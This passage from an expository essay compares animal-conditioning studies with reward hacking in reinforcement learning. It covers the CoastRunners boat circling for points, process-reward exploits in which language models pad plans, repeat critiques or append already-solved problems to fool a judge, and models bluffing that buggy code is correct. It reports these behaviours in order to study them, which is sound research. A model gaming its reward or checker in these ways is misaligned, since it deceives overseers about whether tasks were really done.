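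The walk could plausibly have helped the agent learn that a payout was coming, even though it did nothing to earn the money. An agent of this type sees only the last few frames of the game, and it learned from stretches of five steps at a time, much shorter than the 30-tick delay. To connect an investment with its payout, it needs something on the screen that changes as the payout approaches, and its own position can do that. Staddon and Simmelhag describe something similar in pigeons, which often pace or turn in circles on schedules that require them to wait between responses.

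Existing habit of the kind pigeons have explains little here, because the networks started with random weights and had no history of foraging. The five agents did share the same board layout and a limited view of time. A direct test would be to train new agents with a visible countdown on the screen. If the walk serves as a timer, they should need it less. If it results from accidental reward, they should develop detours as often as before.

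The routine also scored fairly well. The agents averaged 69.6 points, beating five of the six planning programs that the researchers ran for comparison, though the best of those scored 190. The walk was part of a routine that included a profitable investment, and nothing in training would discourage that routine until the agent happened to find a better one.

A newer case involves language models that can use tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) built training sets in which superficial cues in the prompt were correlated with the tool a task called for. Agents trained by reinforcement learning came to choose tools by these cues instead of by what the task needed. This shortcut grew stronger as the correlation increased, and it largely disappeared below a correlation of about 80 per cent. An additional reward for using a tool only when needed, as judged by another language model, eliminated the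 shortcut without hurting performance.

Both explanations partly fit this result. The cue contributed nothing, and the agents learned to rely on it because it coincided with reward, as Skinner would have expected. But they did so more readily when the cue's meaning matched the tool, which suggests that associations already in the model influenced which coincidences it learned. Agents that were better at using a tool also appeared more prone to the shortcut. The researchers had built the correlation into the data, so these agents met it throughout training. Chance pairings that come and go have a much weaker effect, and the 80 per cent threshold suggests that the agents would have ignored most of them.

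## The view that dense and shaped rewards create exploits

An exploit earns reward, unlike a pigeon's ritual, which must have some other explanation, such as chance or habit. One long-standing view in machine learning is that designers often supply that reward themselves by rewarding progress as well as success. A learner can collect each extra reward without doing the task, while a reward for success alone leaves nothing to collect along the way.

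People who hold this view still use dense reward, because agents often fail to learn without it. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, calls shaping "powerful but precarious". Researchers disagree about what causes the danger and whether a designer can remove it while still rewarding progress.

### The bicycle and the boat

The standard example comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, which trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Learning both at once is hard, so the researchers guided the agent with shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. At first, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed towards the goal, with no penalty for heading away.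 It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and completed the rest without a penalty.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the other famous case, an agent that the company trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average about 20 per cent higher than human players.

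Both learners went round in circles, but for somewhat different reasons. Randløv and Alstrøm added a bonus that pulled the agent away from its goal. In CoastRunners, OpenAI used the game's own score without adding a bonus, and assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The boat is therefore weak evidence that shaping spoils a good reward, because the score was a poor reward to begin with. It does show the danger of rewards that a learner can collect repeatedly. If the targets had stayed down once hit, circling the lagoon would soon have stopped earning points.

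### Bonuses that cancel out

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a goal worth 10 lies ten steps away. Each step towards it earns a bonus of 1, stepping back costs nothing, and the agent discounts future reward by γ = 0.99 per step. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns the bonus on every other step, which is worth

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²) = 1 / 0.0199 ≈ 50

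An agent that walks straight to the goal collects ten bonuses and the goal reward, for a discounted total of about 19. The goal reward would have to be nearly 49 before finishing earned more than moving back and forth one step away from the goal.

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for stepping back, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly what the charge should be. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might measure how far along the task the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

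F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. In the example, let the potential be the number of steps gained, so the start has a potential of 0 and the next square a potential of 1. Stepping forward pays 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Stepping back pays 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, and because this comes one step later, it is worth −0.99 at the start. The round trip earns exactly nothing.

The same cancellation happens along any path. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

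[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in the middle cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first term on the right is zero if the attempt finishes in a state with a potential of zero, and it shrinks towards zero with γ^T if the attempt never finishes. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so nothing the agent does can change it. In the example the total bonus is zero, because the last step into the goal cancels everything the agent gained on the way. The straight walk is then worth about 9.1, the discounted value of the goal, and rocking back and forth is worth nothing.

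Klassen gives the proof in terms of single decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. With the bonuses added, the new value is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted is the same for every action in s, so the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* add that the advantage of each action over the best one does not change either.

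Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses that were not potential-based. Their work is the best theoretical support for the view that added rewards create exploits, but it also narrows that view considerably, to bonuses that do not cancel out. A potential-based bonus can arrive at every step, making the reward as dense as possible, without adding an exploit.

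### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not specify how to find a useful potential. Klassen explains that the ideal choice is to set Φ(s) to the best total reward achievable from s, which would make learning easy. But a designer who knew that value for every state would already have solved the task, so in practice designers estimate it. In one test by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid where its moves went in the intended direction only about 80 per cent of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the moves that went astray.

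A poor estimate can slow learning. Wiewiora compared two learners that keep a table of estimated values for each action. One receives potential-based bonuses, while the other receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both make identical corrections to their tables, and under the usual rules for choosing actions they also behave identically. A potential is therefore a first guess about which states are promising, and further experience can correct it. But if the initial estimates are too low, the time a learner needs to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

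The theorem also applies to faulty rewards, so potential-based shaping leaves their optimal policies unchanged. If OpenAI had added potential-based bonuses for progress round the CoastRunners course, circling in the lagoon would have remained the better policy, because hitting the targets would still have earned more reward than finishing.

A designer also can't infer from a guarantee about the best policy what an agent will learn in limited training. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, tested this on three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards. They took written instructions from players' forums and rewarded agents for following them. To avoid language-model errors, they wrote a program that compared the agent's moves with the correct ones for each sentence. All the agents also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

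| Reward for following instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Only for complete matches, in the right order | 100% |
| Half reward for partial matches, in the right order | 73.3% |
| Partial matches, in any order | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues sized the rewards so that a partial match always earned less in total than a complete one. Finishing the room was still the best policy, but many agents never learned it. When order didn't matter, agents kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, walking left to the door, even though they had no key to open it. By the definitions used so far, this is a mistake rather than an exploit, since the agents would have earned more by doing the task. It is the same kind of trap as a small reward for walking back over known tiles.

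The harm in the experiment came from rewarding behaviour that only resembled progress, not from intermediate reward in general. In the easiest room, agents with instructions learned faster than agents without them. Removing some of the intermediate instructions did not significantly slow learning, so a few well-chosen rewards may be enough.

### How experts write rewards

Designers rarely use potentials. They usually try a reward, see what the agent does and adjust it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92 per cent of whom said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

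The same researchers then watched 30 people from four American research universities train agents for a game called Hungry Thirsty. Seventeen were doctoral students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates with training in reinforcement learning. Each participant had an hour, and each of the ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

The game takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose four rewards, for when the agent was hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. From the start, they could have chosen the correct solution, a reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every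 algorithm available to them could learn from that reward.

All but one of the 30 participants shaped the reward anyway. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each participant's final reward values and compared it with the best policy for the real score. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53 per cent, led to behaviour their designers did not want.

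For example, one participant chose rewards by ranking the agent's possible situations. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and got 1, being only hungry got 0.3, being only thirsty got −0.35, and being both was worst and got −1. This ranking is sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. The agent earns 0.3 a step there, while a trip to the food risks making it thirsty as well as hungry, which earns −1 a step. Most participants (83 per cent) chose rewards in this way, by asking how good each situation was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that an agent's rewards add up over time. The bicycle reward had the same flaw. Driving towards the goal is better than driving away from it, but if the reward reflects only this comparison, the agent can keep earning it by driving in circles.

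Trial and error also led participants to discard better rewards. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded one that did much better with one or more standard algorithms. Testing rewards on one setup is also misleading. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking almost uncorrelated with the original (0.07). In a comparison of 107 rewards across four algorithms, the unshaped score was the best reward for two of the algorithms.

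The study is good evidence that trained people write dense rewards with the wrong optimum, even for a toy problem with a known answer. It is weaker evidence about sparse reward, because only one participant left the reward unshaped. It also covers only one game, and its results are calculated for an ideal learner, whereas real learners may not find every flaw.

### Rewarding a language model step by step

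Language models that solve mathematical problems write out their reasoning before giving an answer. A trainer can reward the answer, or can reward each step using a *process reward model*, a second model trained to judge whether a step is correct. Rewarding each step is a form of dense reward, with the added weakness that the scores come from a neural network that can be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the process reward model gives higher scores to steps that merely look plausible, the language model may learn "to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

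In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) showed how summing step rewards can create an exploit. They trained a process reward model on solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, then used it to train three models from the Qwen2.5 family. The standard method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. In one training example, a model wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of working. The reward model gave the planning steps high scores and several of the later steps low ones. Summing gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six steps of working received negative credit. Training on such sums makes planning more likely and solving less likely. The models learned to write plans and stop, and training collapsed almost at once.

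Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum, so a solution scores only as high as its worst step, and adding good steps can't raise the score. In the same example, every step then received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most negative credit. With this change, step-by-step reward reached about the same accuracy as rewarding correct answers, in 30 per cent of the training steps. But they also saw models that put everything into a single step or wrote no steps at all, and each problem needed its own fix.

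Other teams have seen similar exploits, and their form usually depends on how the step scores enter the total reward. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gives 40 per cent weight to the average step score and 60 per cent to a verdict on the whole solution. During training, the reward and the number of steps rose together, presumably because easy, safe steps raise the average. Under a different formula with no penalty linked to the number of steps, models shortened their solutions to one step. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a process reward for resembling human ones. The model first learned to write far too many critiques. After the researchers changed how they measured resemblance, it learned to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its reward for correct final judgements fell.

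These cases support the view that step rewards are easy to exploit, but two tricks that needed no reward for intermediate steps point to the judge as the cause. One appeared in *ScalePRM* when the models received only a verdict on the whole response. After failing the problem, a model would append a different problem that was already solved, and the judge would award full marks. Cheng and colleagues also found that long, repetitive answers could pass the checker that compared final answers with the correct ones, and these false passes ruined a model within five updates.

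The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known decision against process rewards, on similar grounds. It trained its R1 models mainly by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the rewards for reasoning tasks came from fixed rules, which checked the final answer to a maths problem or ran a program against test cases. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required tags. R1-Zero, the version trained with these rules alone, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition.

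The R1 team tried process rewards early on and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts their three reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, and a learned judge of steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs retraining. The team also avoided neural reward models for whole answers, on the same grounds. When they later used such models to make R1 more helpful and harmless, they confined them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Their experience is therefore evidence against learned judges in general, although researchers often cite their reasons for dropping process rewards as a verdict on dense reward. Showing that density adds to the problem would take a direct comparison of dense and sparse rewards from equally reliable judges.

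Developers increasingly use step-level judges, but researchers know less about their weaknesses than about those of judges that score whole answers, according to *Reward Under Attack* (2026).

### Partial credit that keeps the goal

Most recent methods keep step rewards but use the final result to constrain them. Cheng and colleagues got their best model by adding checked answers for just 10 per cent of the training data. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes two other approaches. PRIME derives its step rewards from the outcomes of the model's own attempts, so nobody has to label steps. Posterior-GRPO, which trains models to write code, makes the reward for reasoning depend on what happens when the code runs, so a model gains little from reasoning that only looks good.

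Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, went further and proved that, under one assumption, their dense reward has the same best policies as a reward for the final answer. They start from a worked solution and break it into *reasoning points*, such as intermediate results, with the answer as the last point. The score φ(s) is the number of these points that the model has reached so far. Each segment of the model's reasoning earns the increase in that score:

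reward for a segment = φ(after) − φ(before)

The model earns nothing for reaching a point again, so it can't gain reward by circling. But if the reward were a simple count of points reached, training could still favour a failed attempt over a successful one. Suppose the worked solution has ten points. An attempt that reaches the first nine but misses the answer scores 9, while one that finds the answer by a different route and passes only two of the earlier points scores 3.

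To correct this, the method gives full credit for any point that later progress has made unnecessary. An attempt that reaches the answer therefore gets credit for all ten points, whatever its route, and every other attempt scores less. If some policy always reaches the answer, the policies that always do so are exactly the ones with the highest expected score, both under this method and under a reward for the answer alone.

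Progressive point matching resembles potential-based shaping, with φ as the potential, except that a failed attempt keeps its partial credit. Potential-based shaping would remove that credit at the end of the attempt, so that all failures earned the same. Keeping the credit is the scheme's main appeal on very hard problems, because when every attempt fails, a reward for the answer alone gives the agent nothing to learn from.

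The argument assumes that certain success is possible. Suppose instead that the only way to reach the answer is a gamble that works half the time and otherwise reaches no points, for an expected score of 5. A cautious method that always reaches nine points but never the answer scores 9. Point matching therefore favours the cautious method, although a reward for the answer would favour the gamble.

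The results are promising on long problems. Fu and colleagues trained a small model on artificial maths problems that needed reasoning chains of different lengths. At a length of 16, it solved 41.5 per cent with point matching, 8.4 per cent with a reward for the answer only, and 7.5 per cent with a conventional process reward for logically consistent steps. At a length of 8, it solved 65.2 per cent with point matching, 68.4 per cent with the answer-only reward, and 32.9 per cent with the process reward. The advantage of point matching is less clear on real competition problems. On the 2025 edition of the American competition, a model trained with point matching averaged 53.5 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for one trained on answers alone.

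On a set of very hard problems, a model trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes) did learn an unwanted habit of guessing the answer and stopping early. A model trained with half that limit, which gave it almost no chance of finishing a problem, did better when the researchers later gave both models 16,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues suspect that pressure to finish within the limit caused the guessing. Their proof also assumes a reliable way to detect which points an attempt has reached. In the maths experiments, another language model did the detecting, and the published results cover accuracy but not how often a model fooled it.

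### The reply from animal training

Animal trainers have reason to distrust the opposite extreme, in which reward comes only at the end. A dog that gets a treat after a long sequence of actions may not connect it with the right one. Many trainers therefore use a clicker at the moment of the correct action to signal that a treat will follow. Earlier evidence on pigeons fits this practice, since badly timed food during hand training produced the pendulum-like head-swinging. On this argument, feedback on individual steps should reduce misdirected behaviour because the learner is less likely to credit the wrong action.

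A neuroscientist who has spent 20 years training rats and mice has proposed applying the idea to language models. In the laboratory, a beep marks the correct action, and as long as the beeps are reliable, the food can become irregular and gradually rarer. With a language model, a human trainer would mark where its reasoning first went wrong, show it a better continuation and test it again on the same prompt. The proposal is based on experience with animals and reports no experiments on language models. The neuroscientist claims only limited knowledge of AI training and presents the proposal as something to test.

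Results from process reward models suggest that the advice on timing may carry over to spurious behaviour but not to exploits. Good timing corrects a learner's mistake about which action earned the reward, so it should reduce spurious behaviour. An exploit involves no such mistake, because the exploiting action did earn the reward. If a faulty judge rewards a model for repeating a critique, immediate feedback will make the model learn to repeat critiques sooner.

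A click also differs from most step rewards. It shows the dog which action the treat is for, and the trainer decides whether a treat follows. A process reward model's score is usually added directly to the total reward that the language model learns to maximise, so the language model can increase its reward without ever solving the problem. Potential-based bonuses are closer to a clicker because they identify useful steps without changing which behaviour gets the most reward in the end.

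## The view that scarce reward drives learners towards exploits

Designers use dense reward because full success may be too rare to learn from. Some people think this scarcity itself leads to exploits. They argue that when the expected behaviour is rarely rewarded, a learner tries other things and eventually finds one that the scorer wrongly rewards. If they are right, rewarding partial progress could make exploits less common, whereas critics of dense reward expect it to make them more common.

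Rats and pigeons vary their behaviour more when food is unlikely, within limits. But none of the experiments contained a loophole, so the results aren't evidence that animals cheat. Language models can exploit their rewards, but scarcity affects them mainly through how training weights a rare success.

### Rats, pigeons and unlikely food

Psychologists have long known that behaviour becomes more varied during extinction. It is hard to say why, because extinction changes several things at once. The animal eats less, responds less often and no longer has any reason to keep to the movement that used to earn food.

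In *Timing and the control of variation*, Gharib, Derby and Roberts (2001) found a clearer case. Once a signal had been on for 40 seconds, a rat's next bar press turned it off and produced food. On about a fifth of trials, the signal stayed on for 195 seconds and no food came. On these trials, how long the rats held the bar down varied much more after the usual feeding time had passed. Holding time had never affected whether a press earned food, so the rats were not just drifting away from a movement that reward had kept uniform.

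In *Variation of bar-press duration*, Roberts and Gharib (2006) saw rats' bar presses suddenly lengthen after the usual feeding time. The first explanation they considered was frustration, the reaction to a missing reward on which the psychologist Abram Amsel built a theory. In their second experiment, Gharib, Derby and Roberts separated the omission of an expected reward from a low expectation of reward. Low expectation strongly affected how long the rats pressed, while omission had little effect. The researchers proposed the rule that the less reward an animal expects, the more the form of its behaviour varies.

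*Effect of Reward Probability on Spatial and Temporal Variation* (Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell, 2010) describes how Gharib, Gade and Roberts (2004) tested this rule directly. Rats pressed a bar during one of two signals. Trials under one signal always ended with food, and trials under the other did so 25 per cent of the time. The two kinds of trial came in random order, so the rats were equally hungry and had eaten equally recently in both. The length of time they held the bar down still varied more under the 25 per cent signal.

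The usual explanation is that when food is scarce, an animal has less to lose and more to gain by trying something new. A rat that presses in an odd way may miss its reward, but that reward was unlikely anyway, and another source of food would be worth more to it.

Stahlman and colleagues then extended the test to six pigeons and a much wider range of odds. A circle in one of six colours appeared on a touchscreen, and each peck inside it had a 20 per cent chance of ending the trial. The colour determined whether the chance of food at the end was 100, 35.3, 12.5, 4.4, 1.5 or 0.6 per cent. Each bird made about 80,000 pecks over 66 daily sessions. The rule held for some features of the pecks but not for others.

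| Feature of the peck | What happened as food became less likely |
|---|---|
| Duration | No change |
| Horizontal position | More variable, with the clearest rise between 12.5 and 4.4 per cent |
| Vertical position | Less variable |
| Time before the first peck of a trial | Longer on average, but no more variable |
| Time between later pecks | More variable |

The exceptions make some sense. Pigeons peck to eat, and the best way to eat is the same whether food is common or rare. Vertical position varied most when food was certain because the birds' aim drifted down towards the food tray below the screen, much as the Brelands' pigs had drifted into rooting.

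When the researchers repeated the experiment with a black dot in the middle of each circle, the share of pecks on target rose from 49 per cent when food was certain to 61 per cent at the lowest odds. If rare reward had merely made the birds' aim less accurate, that share should have fallen.

The word "variation" overstates the change in timing. Most gaps between pecks lasted about a second, whatever the odds of food. When food was unlikely, roughly 2 per cent of the gaps came from a separate group that typically lasted about ten seconds, so the birds mostly kept their normal rhythm and occasionally took a break. These breaks aren't a new way of pecking, though they might give a bird time to look elsewhere.

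Pigeons vary their pecks more when food is unlikely, even when pecking can't bring them food. Blaisdell, Stolyarova and Stahlman (2016), in *The Law of Expect or a Modified Law of Effect*, review an experiment in which each coloured circle stayed on for ten seconds and food then followed with a probability between 100 and 0.6 per cent, whatever the bird did. Pecks were again more scattered and less regularly timed when food was unlikely. These birds had nothing to gain by varying their pecks, so the tendency doesn't depend on variation being useful at the time.

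The effect was weaker in a more natural setting. Stahlman and Blaisdell (2011), in *Reward Probability and the Variability of Foraging Behavior in Rats*, trained rats to look for cereal buried in one of 16 cups. A wooden block marked the correct cup. With one block the cup always held food, and with another it did so 20 per cent of the time. The rats searched an average of 2.1 cups per trial with the reliable block and 2.8 with the unreliable one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The spread differed more clearly, as no rat ever searched more than seven cups in a trial with the reliable block, but they sometimes searched as many as 17 with the unreliable one. The timing of the searches and the distance between them did not change.

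### Neuringer's objection

In *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* (2004), Allen Neuringer called the effects of scarce reward on variation in behaviour "small and inconsistent" and concluded that it is "more important what one reinforces than how frequently".

Allen Neuringer had good evidence that animals vary their behavior a great deal when variation itself earns food. In a 1985 experiment, he and Suzanne Page had pigeons make sequences of eight pecks on two keys. A sequence earned food only if it differed from each of the previous 50, and the birds came close to pecking at random. When the researchers dropped this requirement but gave food just as often, the birds fell back on easy sequences, such as eight pecks on one key. In 1989 Armando Machado changed both how much pigeons had to vary and how often varying earned food. The birds varied about as much as he required, and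 the frequency of food had almost no influence.

Stahlman and Blaisdell (2011), in *The modulation of operant variation by the probability, magnitude, and delay*, replied that Neuringer's position had been defensible in 2004 but later evidence had superseded it. They gave six pigeons grain on either 12.5 or 4.4 per cent of trials, for either 2.8 or 25.2 seconds each time. The horizontal spread of pecks was 57.2 screen units when food was both rare and brief, and averaged 41.2 in the other three conditions, which did not differ from one another. In a second experiment, delaying food by four seconds also made pecking more variable.

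The pattern suggests that the birds responded to how much food they could expect overall. Trials averaged 0.12 seconds of access to grain when access was rare and brief, and 1.1 seconds when it was rare but long. In the rare but long condition, pecking was no more scattered than when food was nearly three times as likely.

These results answer the objection that the effect is inconsistent better than the objection that it is small. With brief access to grain, the pigeons pecked no more variably at a reward probability of 12.5 per cent than at 100 per cent, so an experiment confined to that range would find no effect. Rats' presses varied more at 25 per cent, so the cut-off is not universal. Even at the lowest expected reward, the spread of the pigeons' pecks grew by only about 39 per cent, and the birds still aimed at the same place. Their pecking did not resemble the near-random pecking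 of birds that earned food by varying.

Neuringer's conclusion also fits exploits well, because a trick that passes the checker is one of the behaviours that earn reward. Scarce reward may affect how soon a learner finds the trick, but the learner repeats it because it is rewarded.

### Whether variation finds anything

Blaisdell and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which a hidden store of food opens up away from the circle on the screen. A bird whose pecks were more scattered would be more likely to find it. The argument about exploits depends on this step, since a loophole is a kind of hidden store, but the pigeon experiments never included a hidden store. In their open-field study, Stahlman and Blaisdell described direct evidence that variation leads to better-rewarded actions as "the next step".

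They do cite some indirect evidence that variation can help an animal find something better. Adult Bengalese finches have a nearly fixed song, but they can use its tiny variations to shift their singing away from notes that set off an unpleasant noise. In another experiment, rats that earned food for varying their behaviour discovered more efficient ways of getting food sooner than rats that did not. But those rats varied their behaviour because they were directly rewarded for it, not because reward was scarce.

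Expectation may not be needed to explain all of the extra variation. Blaisdell and colleagues also tried a model in which every possible response suppresses the others. Reward strengthens a response and its suppression of the others, while a failure to earn reward weakens that suppression, so the other responses reappear. In simulations of learners with ten possible actions, this model explained more of the data than the traditional one, but not all of it. Their rule about expectation also left some of the data unexplained, and they concluded that both were necessary. In the suppression model, scarcity brings back behaviour that the learner already had, so it would produce an exploit only if the exploit was already among the ten actions.

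### Variation in a program that keeps failing

The standard learning rule does not make a program vary more when reward is scarce. When every attempt at a problem fails, the program learns nothing, so its policy stays as varied as it was. The closest match to the animals' behaviour occurs when the baseline is too high, which makes the program less likely to repeat what it just did. But this is a response to missing an expected reward, which had little effect on the rats. The effect also disappears once the baseline falls to match the poor results, whereas the animals kept varying their behaviour for as long as they expected little reward.

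A designer can add variation deliberately, and Vastola and Rajan's pursuit model shows why this helps. More random variation in the agent's movements makes its target effectively larger, because a wider spread of attempts produces more hits. However, the researchers set the amount of variation in advance, so scarce reward doesn't increase it.

In that model, reward that is hard to reach slows learning far more than reward that is rare in time, because the agent gets almost no useful signal until some of its attempts land near the target. Adding time steps does not change the agent's typical starting distance from the target, but each extra dimension in which the agent must be accurate increases it. Learning time therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. By the same reasoning, reward is not scarce for a model that often answers correctly, even if only its final answers are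 rewarded.

Vastola and Rajan's model has one target and no exploits, but its formula suggests what would happen with two targets. Suppose the intended solution lies six units from where the agent starts, and a loophole of the same size and reward lies three units away. If each were the only target, the loophole would take less than a hundred-thousandth as long to learn as the intended solution. The agent would therefore learn the loophole long before it got any useful signal from the intended solution, without needing to search more widely than usual.

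### The weight on a lone success

Many language models train with a rule that gives extra weight to rare successes. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, has the model try the same problem several times and scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The example with eight attempts earlier stopped after subtracting the average. The division rescales the result by how much the scores in the group differ. With all-or-nothing scoring and a share p of successes, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that the advantages then become

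success: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

failure: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

For a group of 16 attempts, this gives the following weights:

| Successes out of 16 | Each success | Each failure | All successes together | Each success without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 | 0.06 |

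A lone success gets nearly four times the weight of a success in a group where half the attempts succeed. If the lone success is an exploit, training strongly reinforces it. If the same exploit appears alongside seven legitimate successes, it gets a weight of 1 and they get a combined weight of 7. Rare reward therefore strengthens the first exploit found, and also leaves no legitimate successes to be reinforced alongside it.

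The total push from successes, however, shrinks as success becomes rare. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives that the combined weight of all successes is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). In the table, this combined weight falls from 8 to 3.87. A model that rarely succeeds on a problem therefore gets a smaller total push from it, but that push is concentrated on very few attempts.

Partial credit can reduce the weight on a lone full score. Suppose one attempt out of 16 scores 1 and the other 15 earn partial credit that averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The group's average is 0.531 and its standard deviation is 0.271, so the full score gets a weight of (1 − 0.531)/0.271, or about 1.73. Under all-or-nothing scoring, each success would get the same weight if four of the 16 attempts succeeded.

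But this works only because the partial scores differ. Giving every failed attempt the same partial reward doesn't help. If all 15 failed attempts earned exactly 0.5, the weight of the lone full score would again be 3.87.

Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for about half of the contrast between rare and common success. Without it, a lone success gets 0.94 and each of eight successes gets 0.5, a ratio of 1.9 instead of 3.9. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, improves the plain success rate p. With very large groups, standard GRPO instead improves 2 arcsin √p, which gives extra weight to progress on the hardest and easiest problems. A small gain on a problem that the model solves one time in 16 counts about twice as much as the same gain on a problem it solves half the time.

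*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that not dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cuts the advantage of a lone success by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of 8, and by a factor of up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Much of this reduction is a change of scale, which a larger learning rate could offset. The weight of a rare success relative to a common one matters more to whether an agent learns an exploit.

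None of these studies has shown that the extra weight produces more exploits. The closest test, in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), compared the accuracy of versions of the rule on school maths problems, using a model with a billion parameters. After 80 training steps, the standard version reached 52.6 per cent. Two runs without the division, which also dropped an adjustment for answer length, reached 52.9 and 54.4 per cent, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. These were short runs of a small model, so they are weak evidence of how a rare trick would spread over a longer period.

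Scarce reward also favours a rare honest success as much as a rare exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides the answers a checker accepts into correct ones and exploits, and notes that expected reward depends only on their total. Training can therefore raise the reward while the share of exploits grows, and even while correct answers become rarer. Whether this happens depends on the model's current behaviour, so it can begin or end partway through training.

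The danger depends on which kind of success the model is likely to produce first. Suppose one attempt in 100 finds an exploit. If 30 in 100 succeed honestly, the first rewarded attempt will be an exploit about 3 per cent of the time. If only one in 1,000 succeeds honestly, the figure is about 91 per cent. Scarce honest success is therefore dangerous when the exploit is easier to find, but not when the exploit is just as rare or absent.

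### A bluff that always pays

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested directly how the honest success rate affects an exploit. One of their tasks asks a model whether a short Python program is correct. If the model reports a bug, it has to give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. If it calls the program correct, no test can fully confirm the answer, so the model receives a fixed reward without a check. The exploit is to bluff by calling a buggy program correct, which always gets the fixed reward.

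Let b be the payment for the bluff, r the payment for a confirmed bug and p the rate at which the checker accepts the model's evidence. Reporting the bug earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when

pr / b > 1

Suppose a model's evidence holds up 70 per cent of the time and the reward for a confirmed bug is 1. Honest reporting then earns more on average than a bluff rewarded with 0.5, but less than one rewarded with 0.8, even though the model can do the honest task more often than not.

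The researchers trained models on this task, on logic puzzles, and on maths problems where "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest kind of answer in at most 20 per cent of the cases where bluffing was possible. Most runs with pr/b well below 1 collapsed, and none above 1 did. They used the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the extra weight that this division gives to lone successes cannot explain the result.

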